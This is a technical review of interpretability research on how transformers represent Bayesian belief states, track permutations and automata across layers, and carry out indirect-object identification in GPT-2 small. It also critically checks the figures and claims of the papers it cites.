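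A transformer could follow this recipe with two layers. The first attention block would bring the two previous bits to each position, and the first MLP would multiply them with the current bit. The second attention block would then average the products separately for each hypothesis, and the second MLP would turn the averages into a belief. Attention would still add up independent contributions, but each would come from three tokens together. This is only one possible design, and none of the experiments below shows that a trained network uses it.

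The zero also depends on the formula's assumptions. Attention weights can depend on the current token, but the constrained update does not use this dependence. For example, a head could attend to the previous bit if it equals the current one and to the first position otherwise. Its output would then reveal the XOR of the two bits without an MLP.

### Beliefs that no single layer holds

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and fitted a linear regression from its activations to the exact beliefs, as they had done for Mess3. The final residual stream did not contain the belief geometry, and no other single layer gave a good fit either. The regression succeeded only when they joined the residual streams of all layers into one vector.

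The paper explains the result for the final layer by noting that different beliefs can imply the same prediction. After a single 0 or a single 1, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that next bit is 1, the probability that the following bit is also 1 is 2/3 in the first case and 1/3 in the second. Later positions can't use the final residual stream, which only the unembedding reads, so the network can discard any distinction there that doesn't affect the next token. In Mess3, different beliefs always imply different predictions, so the final layer has to preserve the geometry.

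This does not explain why the earlier layers also lack a complete belief. A recurrent network would need one because it passes on only its state. In a transformer, a later position can attend to the earlier tokens again, so the network does not have to assemble the whole belief in one place. It may compute one part in one layer and another part elsewhere.

The network doesn't use the joined vector, because each layer reads only the current running total. A regression on all the totals can take their differences and so recover what each layer wrote, even if a later layer cancelled it. The regression also has several times as many inputs, which makes any target easier to fit. Although the result is good evidence that the activations contain the beliefs, it is weak evidence that any component uses them.

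To rule out an explanation by next-token predictions alone, Shai and colleagues compared the distances between beliefs recovered from the network with two other sets of distances. They agreed closely with the distances between exact beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and poorly with the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The close agreement is partly expected, because the regression used to recover the beliefs was fitted to the exact beliefs. Once the regression succeeds, the poor agreement mostly reflects the process that generated the data. The main evidence against that explanation is that the regression could separate beliefs with identical next-token predictions.

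### Attention in a four-layer model

A small project that grew out of a two-and-a-half-day hackathon in 2025 studied the attention blocks themselves. Its participants trained a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer and no layer normalisation on random-random-XOR. They again found the belief geometry by joining all layers. When they applied the constrained update to this process, they got the zero derived above and concluded that the formula needs to change.

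They report that the model reached 89 per cent of optimal performance, meaning that the lowest possible loss was 89 per cent of the model's loss. This is less impressive than it seems, because always guessing 50:50 would score at least 67 per cent. That strategy has a loss of one bit per token, while the lowest possible loss is at least 2/3 of a bit, since two of every three bits are random even to a predictor that knows where the groups begin. Guessing would score higher still on short sequences, because even a perfect predictor needs time to find the groups.

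Some heads resembled those in the Mess3 models in that their attention decayed with distance, but they were in the last layer rather than the first. The researchers could not link the rate of decay, which may differ between heads, to any property of the process. The value vectors formed visible clusters for 0 and 1 but were far from parallel.

These similarities are weak evidence that the model implements a modified version of the constrained update. By the last layer, a source position contains the results of three earlier layers, so decaying attention no longer means that the head adds up single tokens. Value vectors may also cluster by token only because the token's embedding is still in the residual stream. The participants call their findings preliminary, and they changed their conclusions after the hackathon when they found small errors in their derivation of the attention pattern and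 their analysis of the value vectors.

### Refining a belief layer by layer

Mess3 is a simpler setting for studying what further layers add. The first version of Piotrowski and colleagues' paper covered only single-layer models, but in the ICML 2025 version they report that later layers refine the first layer's constrained beliefs.

"Refine" could describe several mechanisms. Simplex (2025) emphasises that a value vector can depend only on the source position. This restriction is less severe above the first layer, because the source position already contains information about earlier tokens. A second-layer head could therefore fetch an approximate belief from the previous position, and the MLP after it could apply Bayes' rule once, using the current token.

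With the settings from the one-layer example ($x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$), this would work well. After three 0s, the constrained probability of state A is 0.827 and the exact one is 0.788. The constrained probability at the previous position is 0.747. One move changes it to 0.561, and Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.561}{0.6 \times 0.561 + 0.2 \times 0.439} = 0.793.$$

The error falls from 0.039 to less than 0.005 because Mess3's past states have less and less influence on its current state, so each update shrinks any error in the old belief. Another layer of the same kind would remove the remaining error in this example. The calculation shows that refinement could work this way, but not that trained models do it.

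The same scheme would fail on random-random-XOR, where the constrained belief reflects only the latest token. Each further layer would add one more token of context, so after four such layers the belief would depend on only the last five tokens, but older groups also contain evidence about where the groups begin.

In the 2026 scaling study of Mess3, Farrugia-Roberts measured beliefs only in the last of the models' four layers, so the study covers the quality of the final belief but not the steps that lead to it. As training went on, the excess loss and the probe's error both fell roughly as power laws, meaning that each doubling of the training time reduced each of them by about the same proportion as the last. The study claims only that the two are correlated. Some correlation is expected, because a network cannot predict Mess3 well without encoding the beliefs in its final activations,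 whatever its earlier layers do.

Farrugia-Roberts also gives a simple model of how the probe's error could rise again in the longest run, if training leads to a limit near the Bayesian beliefs instead of exactly on them. In one dimension, let the limit be at 0, let the ideal be at 0.1, and let the network be at $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ units of training:

| Training $n$ | Network's position | Squared distance from the ideal |
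|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.01 |

The error falls, reaches a minimum as the network passes the ideal, and then rises to a plateau. Farrugia-Roberts thought of this model after seeing the error rise, at about 50 million training steps, and used it to predict the plateau before it appeared. The successful prediction supports the model, but a simple version with fitted constants did not match the curve, and one run is limited evidence.

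### Claims about what each layer does

The most detailed claims about layers come from *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025). It trains transformers on tasks with a known exact posterior, which it calls Bayesian wind tunnels. In one task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A ten-token header gives the transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to get the update rule from the input, whereas a Mess3 model can store the rule in its weights. In the bijection task, each sequence randomly pairs 20 inputs one-to-one with 20 outputs. The network receives some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. The correct prediction is equal probability for every output that has not yet appeared.

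On the hidden Markov task, a nine-layer model's entropy (its uncertainty in bits) differed from the exact value by an average of only 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 observations. An MLP that received the whole sequence at once was off by about 0.4 bits. The description is unclear about what the nine-layer model had to predict, since the target is the next observation in one passage and the probabilities of the hidden states in another. If it was the hidden states, the model was trained directly to produce the beliefs, so it is unsurprising that it does.

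Some of the reported numbers also need checking. In a comparison of architectures, a second transformer of nearly the same stated size was off by 0.049 bits, about 650 times as much as the first. Two distributions can have the same entropy but different probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. They report averages of 0.00011 nats for KL divergence and 0.018 for total variation distance. These figures cannot both be right, because a KL divergence that small limits the total variation distance to about 0.007.

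Agarwal and colleagues infer three stages from the networks' internals. The first layer sets up a frame with a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses one by one, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise.

Their evidence for the frame is that the keys in the first layer are nearly orthogonal. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052 in the bijection model, which they compare with 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the expected value for independent random vectors is

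$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \cdot 192}} \approx 0.058,$$

so the trained keys are hardly more orthogonal than chance. In the hidden Markov model, which has 256 dimensions, the keys' average of 0.061 is even higher than the 0.050 expected by chance. The ablations are better evidence that the first layer matters. Removing one particular head in it did far more damage than removing any other head, although this does not show that the head builds a frame.

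For the middle layers, they point to queries that align more and more closely with the keys of outputs that are still possible. They also removed whole layers, including both the attention block and the MLP, and found that removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. They conclude that Bayesian inference needs this depth in both tasks, but they show results only for the bijection task. The error there started at about 0.003 bits, so a tenfold rise would still leave it far below the 1.85 bits of an MLP.

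If inputs never repeat, a single head can eliminate all the seen outputs in the bijection task at once. It can attend equally to every output seen so far, and its OV circuit can lower their logits so that the remaining outputs share the probability equally. With 18 outputs seen, an OV entry of −360 from each output to its own logit lowers that logit by 20, which makes the output's probability negligible. The ablation therefore shows that the trained six-layer network relies on all its layers, but not that the task requires them.

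Agarwal and colleagues also hold that attention mainly routes information while the MLPs do the numerical updating. To test this, they fitted a probe for the posterior's entropy before each sublayer and applied the same probe after it. The MLPs changed the probe's error most. However, they describe both negative and positive values in the plot as improvements, so the direction of the change is unclear. A probe fitted before a sublayer can also get worse just because the sublayer encodes the same information differently. Very different beliefs can also have the same entropy.

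### Longer sequences

A network that has learned the update rule itself should also work on sequences longer than those in training. Agarwal and colleagues tested the nine-layer model on up to 50 observations, together with a variant that they had trained without attention in its top two layers:

| Observations | Full model's error (bits) | Without late attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.00157 |
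| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

They take the full model's gradual loss of accuracy as strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The average errors suggest otherwise. If later tokens cannot affect earlier predictions, the first 20 positions are as accurate in a long sequence as in a short one. The last ten of 30 positions must then have an average error of about 0.037 bits, some 500 times the error at the training length. Exact filtering would not deteriorate this way, because the effect of old errors fades in hidden Markov models of this kind. The error may well rise without a jump, but it rises steeply once the sequence exceeds the training length.

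The full model is still far better on long sequences than the variant, which does worse than the MLP at 50 observations. Late attention evidently helps a network learn a solution that extends beyond 20 observations. But Agarwal and colleagues trained the variant separately, so it may have learned a different method throughout, and we cannot infer from the comparison what the top two attention blocks do in the full model. Both models also use learned position vectors, and training on short sequences leaves the vectors for later positions untrained. Some of the difference may come from how these untrained vectors affect each model.

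Another test swapped the labels of the hidden states in the header, and the error did not change. Any accurate model should pass this test, because every labelling is equally common in the training data.

Mamba, an architecture that carries a state from token to token, had about half the error of the comparison transformer on this task (0.024 bits against 0.049). Its final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Mamba can update its belief state along the sequence, whereas the transformer has only nine layers for 20 updates, too few to give each update its own layer.

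Agarwal and colleagues' results are consistent with at least two ways the transformer could do this. With random five-state transition matrices, the influence of old observations usually fades so quickly that the last ten or so determine the belief almost completely, so the network may not use the earlier ones. Alternatively, it could combine neighbouring updates into larger ones, since exact filtering multiplies one matrix per observation and the matrices can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a task in which every update continues to matter, such as tracking a permutation.

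## Tracking a permutation through many updates

In most hidden Markov models, old observations soon stop mattering, so a network can ignore them and still predict well. But if five cups go through a hundred swaps, leaving out any one swap always gives the wrong final order. A network has to combine all the swaps to answer correctly, and a transformer usually has far fewer layers than there are swaps.

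### Why order matters

Suppose cups A, B and C stand in places 1, 2 and 3. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives B, C, A. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine the final order.

A permutation is any rearrangement of a fixed set of objects, whether it takes one swap or several. Three objects have 6 permutations, collectively called $S_3$, and five have 120, called $S_5$. Computing the combined effect of a sequence of permutations is called a word problem.

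*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why this task can stand in for state tracking in general. Any update to a world with finitely many states is a function from old states to new ones, and tracking the state means composing these functions in order. A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 implies that a large class of such problems, including the simulation of any finite automaton, reduces to tracking permutations of five objects. The permutation problem also reduces to familiar tasks, such as following a program that swaps the entries of a list, a story in which people trade coins, or a chess game whose notation gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. For chess, Merrill and colleagues set up a board on which twelve moves exchange two pieces and leave everything else in place.

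However, the format matters. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make tracking easier. The argument also concerns the hardest sequences a task allows, which may be rare in ordinary games and stories.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

The updates have to stay in order, but we can group them in any way. For example, we can combine swaps 5 to 8 before we know what swaps 1 to 4 did. An associative scan can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on.

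We can write each update as the order it produces from 12345, so swapping places 1 and 2 is 21345. To combine two updates, we pick digits from the earlier one by position, in the order listed by the later one. For 21345 followed by 13245, we pick the digits in positions 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 of 21345, which gives 23145.

| Swaps | Places exchanged | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
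| 1 and 2 | 1↔2, 2↔3 | 23145 | | |
| 3 and 4 | 4↔5, 3↔4 | 12534 | 23514 (swaps 1–4) | |
| 5 and 6 | 1↔5, 2↔4 | 54321 | | |
| 7 and 8 | 3↔5, 1↔2 | 21543 | 45123 (swaps 5–8) | 14235 (all eight) |

If the objects start as ABCDE, they end as ADBCE, the same result as carrying out the swaps one at a time. The entry 45123 describes what swaps 5 to 8 do to any arrangement, not an arrangement the objects are ever in, so someone looking for the current state inside the network would not find it in that entry.

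In a transformer, every position runs its own scan because the model has to give the current order after each update. In round 1, each position combines its own update with the one before it. In round 2, it combines its result with the one from two places back, and in round 3 with the one from four places back. Position 8 covers updates 7–8 after the first round, 5–8 after the second, and 1–8 after the third. The models that performed $k$-hop lookups doubled their reach in the same way, but the text determined where their heads attended, while the distances here are fixed.

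In each round, a head would attend to the position 1, 2 or 4 places back, and its OV circuit would copy the result stored there into an unused part of the residual stream. The MLP would then compose the two permutations. Attention at a fixed distance can't compose them because it only moves and adds vectors, while composition depends on both permutations jointly.

A small MLP can compose two permutations of five digits. Suppose each permutation is stored as 25 numbers, one for each pair of place and digit, with a 1 if the place holds that digit and a 0 otherwise. Place $i$ of the result holds digit $d$ if, for some $j$, the later permutation has $j$ at place $i$ and the earlier one has $d$ at place $j$. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ gives 1 only if $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so 125 neurons cover every combination of $i$, $j$ and $d$. A sublayer can only add to the residual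 stream, so the MLP needs another 50 neurons to cancel the two old permutations.

The number of rounds grows very slowly. Eight updates take 3 rounds, 100 take 7 and 1,000 take 10.

### Shortcuts to automata

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton in this way, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. A sufficiently wide network could memorise the answer to every sequence, so they looked for shortcuts whose width stays moderate.

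For some automata, a constant number of layers is enough. One example is a light switch, where each input either flips the switch or leaves it alone. A head that attends equally to all positions gives the proportion of flips, and an MLP can use that proportion and the position to compute whether the number of flips is odd or even.

Even when order matters, a fixed number of layers may do. Imagine three cards at the corners of a triangle. Every permutation of the cards is a rotation, a flip or a combination of the two. A flip reverses the direction of all later rotations, so a rotation counts as +1 after an even number of flips and as −1 after an odd number:

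| Update | rotate | flip | rotate | rotate | flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution | +1 | | −1 | −1 | |

The contributions sum to −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the number of flips is even, so the cards have made two thirds of a turn and are not flipped. One layer can count the flips at every position, and the next can add up the signed rotations. Two layers are enough for a sequence of any length, provided the MLPs can take remainders of large enough numbers.

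Liu and colleagues generalised this idea using a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which states that any finite automaton can be built from simple parts that pass information in only one direction, just as the flips affect the rotations but not the reverse. If the only parts needed are counters and units that store the latest value written to them, the automaton is called solvable, and a transformer can imitate it with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence. But the width of their construction grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

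Tracking the lift that ignores commands to move past the top or bottom floor takes even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers can do it for any number of floors and commands, if the layers can also take maxima. The network finds the last time the lift was at either end. The lift obeyed every command after that, so adding those commands to the number of the end floor gives the current floor.

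### Why five objects are thought to be harder

With five objects, we can still split off the parity, which is whether the permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. This leaves the 60 even permutations, $A_5$, which do not split further, so the constant-depth construction fails. This failure alone does not rule out a different constant-depth construction.

The argument against any fixed depth comes from circuit complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown that $TC^0$ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. These circuits have constant depth and a polynomial number of gates, which can test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The class $NC^1$ contains $TC^0$ and allows depth to grow logarithmically with input length. Barrington's theorem makes tracking five objects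 one of the hardest problems in $NC^1$, so solving it with $TC^0$ circuits would make the two classes equal.

Most researchers believe that $TC^0 \neq NC^1$, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues proved that if the classes do differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through sequences of every length. They proved the same limit for several state-space models, including Mamba, even though these carry a state from token to token. An ordinary recurrent network can do the task with one layer.

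Despite this limit, a shallow circuit can sometimes guess right. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that such a circuit can compute the permutation's parity and then guess any permutation with that parity. For five objects, this doubles the chance of being right from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. It doesn't help for $A_5$, where every permutation is even.

A fixed stack can also be exact up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough for any finite automaton on inputs of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers for up to about 440,000. Each doubling of the length therefore takes about four more layers. The earlier logarithmic construction needed different weights for every input length and left out the residual connections. The new construction includes those connections and repeats one block of eight layers more times as the input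 grows, so the same weights work at every length. It still assumes idealised attention that divides all its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

### What training finds

To test whether training finds suitable weights, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including those based on $A_5$ and $S_5$, at least one model got more than 99 per cent of states right on new sequences. This was the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling after it had risen. More complex automata needed deeper models. In the few attention patterns they examined, the researchers found heads that marked the lift's last visit to either end, as in their construction, but they did not claim to have identified the models' algorithms in general.

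Merrill and colleagues measured the fewest layers a transformer needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy at each sequence length. They compared three groups with 60 elements each, so that only the rule for combining elements differed. The groups were $A_5$, addition modulo 60, and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, in which order matters but a constant-depth solution exists. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on $A_5$, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers on $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which the complexity argument does not explain. Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for this, that transformers cannot express the constant-depth solution or that training has difficulty finding it.

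### Two mechanisms in trained language models

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined how trained models track permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five. Each token could be any permutation, not just a single swap, and the model had to give the current order after each one. In most experiments they started from Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on permutations. They also used larger Pythia models and GPT-2 models, some with random initial weights.

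The researchers first predicted what their experiments would show if the model used each of several algorithms. In one experiment, a form of activation patching, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model on the changed sequence, and restored the original activations at one layer for all positions up to some point. If this brought back the original answer, the restored positions still carried information that the model needed.

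In the example with eight swaps, the effect of swap 1 reaches position 8 by way of position 2 after one round and position 4 after two. A network that applied one update per layer would move it along more slowly:

| Layers completed | Positions to restore, one update per layer | Positions to restore, scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–8 |

A scan should therefore show a boundary that moves to the right exponentially. A constant-depth solution would gather everything at the last position within a few layers, regardless of sequence length.

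With both three and five objects, Li and colleagues found two patterns. Some models matched the scan. Others seemed to compute the parity of the final order within the first few layers and then use a scan to determine the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for this combination. They found no evidence that any model applied one update per layer or solved the whole task at constant depth.

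For three objects, the method with flips and rotations would work in constant depth, but the models did not learn a constant-depth solution. Models that computed the parity early had completed the first half of that method. They could then have added up signed rotations, but the patching results suggest that they built up the rest of the permutation over growing stretches of the sequence.

### How the mechanisms were told apart

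The clearest test changes the first permutation in a sequence to one with either the same or the opposite parity. When the parity was the same, the final order kept its parity too, and both types of model showed the scan's boundary. When the parity differed, the pure scan models showed the same pattern, but the models that computed parity early did not. Once the last position in those models had the wrong parity, restoring the earlier positions brought back other information about the original answer but left the parity wrong. Only restoring the last position as well corrected it. This test is stronger evidence than a probe for parity because it intervenes on the model.

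Linear probes gave results consistent with the patching. In all the models, the maximum sequence length at which a probe could accurately recover the final order grew exponentially with layer depth. A probe for parity worked from the early layers on in the parity-first models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the scan models. With three objects, the final-order probe at about the second layer of a parity-first model gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3. This would be expected if the probe could recover only the parity, because each parity includes three of the six orders.

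The two types of model also made different mistakes. Both were accurate up to roughly the training length and then got worse abruptly. In scan models, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell below 98 per cent at the same length. Parity-first models still got the parity right at some lengths where they had started to get the order wrong. Scan models generally did better on long sequences.

### Layers or heads

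The patching and probes show how information progresses from layer to layer, but not which parts of the network carry it. Li and colleagues replaced or deleted whole residual-stream vectors, which contain the output of every earlier head and MLP, so these tests cannot show that a particular head fetches a result or that a particular MLP composes two permutations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms. A network that merged three neighbouring stretches at a time, or stretches of uneven length, could produce a similar boundary.

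The attention patterns add some evidence about individual heads. For each head, Li and colleagues measured the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones:

| Model | Highest score of any head, three objects | Highest score of any head, five objects |
|---|---|---|
| Parity first | 90.1% | 83.6% |
| Scan | 3.3% | 5.9% |

The difference is large, and the highest-scoring heads in the parity-first models are in early layers, where the parity appears. But attending to odd permutations is not enough to count them, because a head's output is an average. The head would also need something to compare them with, such as a fixed token that always got the same score as each odd permutation. That token's weight would be $1/(k+1)$ after $k$ odd permutations, and an MLP could work out the parity from it. The scores are not enough to determine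 how the trained heads solve this problem.

In a scan model, the strongest attention links formed a tree in which later layers connected positions further apart, as expected of a scan. But the tree also contained redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, since every position has its own scan. They selected the links by attention weight alone, so the tree does not show what information the heads move.

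The step that combines two permutations is hard to explain even on its own. Researchers have trained small networks only to multiply two group elements, and have proposed different algorithms to explain the same kind of network. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites this dispute as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned. A full account of a scan would have to explain this multiplication in several layers and show that each layer uses the previous layer's result.

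### Which mechanism emerges

Changing only the order of the training data could make a model learn the parity-first method instead of the scan. Architecture and starting weights had a clearer influence, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models learned each method about equally often, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the scan if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-first method if they had not.

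Li and colleagues could also steer which method a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity then learned the parity-first method, even pretrained Pythia models that would normally have learned the scan. Models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, in which certain permutations tended to occur together, always learned the scan. Training first on documents of completely random permutations had no effect. The cause is therefore probably some statistical property of the documents rather than next-token prediction itself, but the researchers did not identify it.

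The type of model becomes apparent early in training. Parity-first models learned the parity for whole sequences before they learned the order, whereas scan models improved on both together. Li and colleagues therefore compared architectures and training tasks by classifying models after 10,000 training steps according to how their accuracy changed with length, without repeating the patching and probing. The reported proportions are reliable only if the link between these errors and the internal signatures holds for all the models.

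Even the pretrained models were trained extensively on permutations, so these experiments do not show that a language model uses either mechanism to track situations described in ordinary language, such as those in a story. Li and colleagues leave that question open.

### Four kinds of assignment

Permuting five objects is the hardest kind of finite state tracking, and many practical tasks are easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to distinguish four levels, which it illustrates with ways of assigning values to variables in a program:

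| Level | Typical assignment | Most demanding part | Layers for that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | `x = 4`, never changed | A register that can be written once | 1 |
| Aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A register that can be overwritten | 1 |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | A counter modulo a prime | 8 |
| General | swap `x` and `y` | A group such as $A_5$ | Probably no fixed number |

"Soluble" means the same as "solvable" above. The table gives the number of layers in the paper's constructions. For a register that can be overwritten, only the latest assignment matters, so one head attends to it and copies its value. For a counter, heads first count how often each amount was added. Several more layers compute the remainders of these counts, and the final MLP combines them.

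Stacking these blocks produces a more complex automaton. Between two blocks, an MLP uses the results so far to look up which update the next block should receive, just as the parity of the flips determined the sign of each rotation. The depths add, so an automaton with $k$ parts, $r$ of them counters, needs $k + 7r$ layers. The three cards have two counters, one modulo 2 and one modulo 3, so this construction uses 16 layers instead of the two in the earlier sketch. The additional layers let fixed weights compute remainders at any length, whereas an MLP in a two-layer model has to learn the answer for each possible count.

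If $TC^0 \neq NC^1$, these stacks can track the first three levels, and only those, at all lengths. Like Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, they use idealised attention whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length. The group in the earlier experiment, $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, belongs to the soluble level, so a solution with a fixed number of layers exists. The growing depth of the trained transformers therefore probably reflects the difficulty of learning that solution. Ordinary softmax attention may be more limited. With a fixed number of bits, it can track only the r-trivial level, or slightly more if it rounds its sums differently.

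### StateBench

The same paper introduces StateBench, a set of test problems for the four levels. Each problem gives starting values for 2 to 16 variables, followed by 8 to 64,000 assignments. The model must pick the correct final values from five options. The researchers generate a problem with swaps and then turn it into easier versions, for example by replacing each swap with an assignment of the value the variable would have received. The four versions therefore have the same number of variables and make their assignments at the same points.

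Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on StateBench problems with 8 to 256 assignments, learned the r-trivial and aperiodic versions well at these lengths but did not fully learn the version with swaps. This seems to conflict with the near-perfect results that Liu and colleagues reported for $S_5$. One likely reason is that the StateBench models learned from the final values alone, whereas Liu and colleagues gave the correct state after every update. When Liu and colleagues hid most of these intermediate states, their transformers often failed too, while a recurrent network still learned the task. StateBench also has up to 16 variables, which can be arranged in far more orders than the five objects in $S_5$.

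The StateBench researchers connect the difficulty to sensitivity, which they measure as the share of steps at which a changed value could alter the final result. Median sensitivity was 0.75 for problems with swaps but only 0.08 for the aperiodic versions, where later assignments erase most earlier ones. Models did worse on the more sensitive problems. Samples of real Python code were often either very sensitive or hardly sensitive at all. The researchers take this as a sign that code requires the harder levels of tracking, but sensitive code need not contain swaps. For example, a running total depends on every item in a list but not on their order.

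### Longer inputs

A transformer that tracks the state well at its training length may still fail on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues show why this can happen in the light-switch task. If the MLP has learned which counts are odd, it hasn't learned what to output for a count that never occurred in training. Their transformers did worse when the proportion of flips changed, even at the same length, and much worse on longer sequences. Varying the position numbers during training helped but did not solve the problem, which suggests that new positions are only part of the cause.

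The StateBench transformers had the same difficulty at all the levels they had learned. Those that encode position by rotating vectors stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while those without position encoding got worse as soon as they exceeded the training length. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, solved the first three levels perfectly up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the training length. It also learned the version with swaps at the training lengths. Its more expressive variant can in theory track every finite automaton, but on the version with swaps it stayed accurate only to about ten times the training lengths. Training evidently did not find a solution that works at every length, even though the architecture can express one.

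Writing out intermediate states is another way to avoid the limit on depth, since each new token then needs only one update. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with such a scratchpad and a preference for recent tokens, and these remained accurate on longer light-switch sequences. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to track permutations if it writes out its steps. In that analysis, however, the transformer can handle much longer sequences for cyclic groups, such as addition modulo a number, but not for groups of all permutations.

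Language models not specially trained on StateBench did worse than those that were. Two 7-billion-parameter models, the transformer Olmo-3 and a version that combines attention with a recurrent architecture, reached about 90 per cent on aperiodic problems. On problems with swaps, they did no better than chance at any length, even in the best of six formats. On the easier levels, the same problem was much harder when written as a series of spreadsheet edits than as statements about "magic numbers" in a text.

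The StateBench researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final values. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic levels. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, or roughly several hundred to a few thousand assignments. The theory of fixed depth does not directly explain these failures. The researchers describe all four as reasoning models, and a model that writes out its steps can perform more sequential updates than its layers allow in a single pass. The soluble problems also do not require depth that grows with length. The results measure how reliably complete systems track a long sequence, but they cannot show whether any of these models uses a scan internally.

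## Attention heads in pretrained language models

Although the permutation-tracking models had only one task, researchers could say more about what each layer contributed than about what each head did. A model trained on ordinary text has to use the same heads for many different tasks. Whether a head is still a useful unit of explanation depends on how cleanly the model divides those tasks among its heads. The best-known study of this question traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs one small grammatical task.

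### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and giving the one left. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

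To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching. They took one head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's queries, without passing through other heads on the way. If the right name lost its lead, the head had sent something useful along that path. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found, and ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

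| Class | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | The same position, by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
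| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Replace the name movers if someone removes them |

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to "went", which a previous-token head has marked as following "John". Both types of head add the position of the first "John" to the representation of the second. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this information and change the queries of the name movers, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. The induction heads use K-composition, the S-inhibition heads use V-composition, and the name movers use Q-composition.

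The evidence that name mover heads copy names comes from their weights. Wang and colleagues multiplied the vector at a name by a name mover's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name's logit was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

In repeated text the induction heads would predict "went", but here their output mainly carries information about position. Altering the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads reduced the correct name's lead by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. A head named for what it does on one task can therefore do something different on another.

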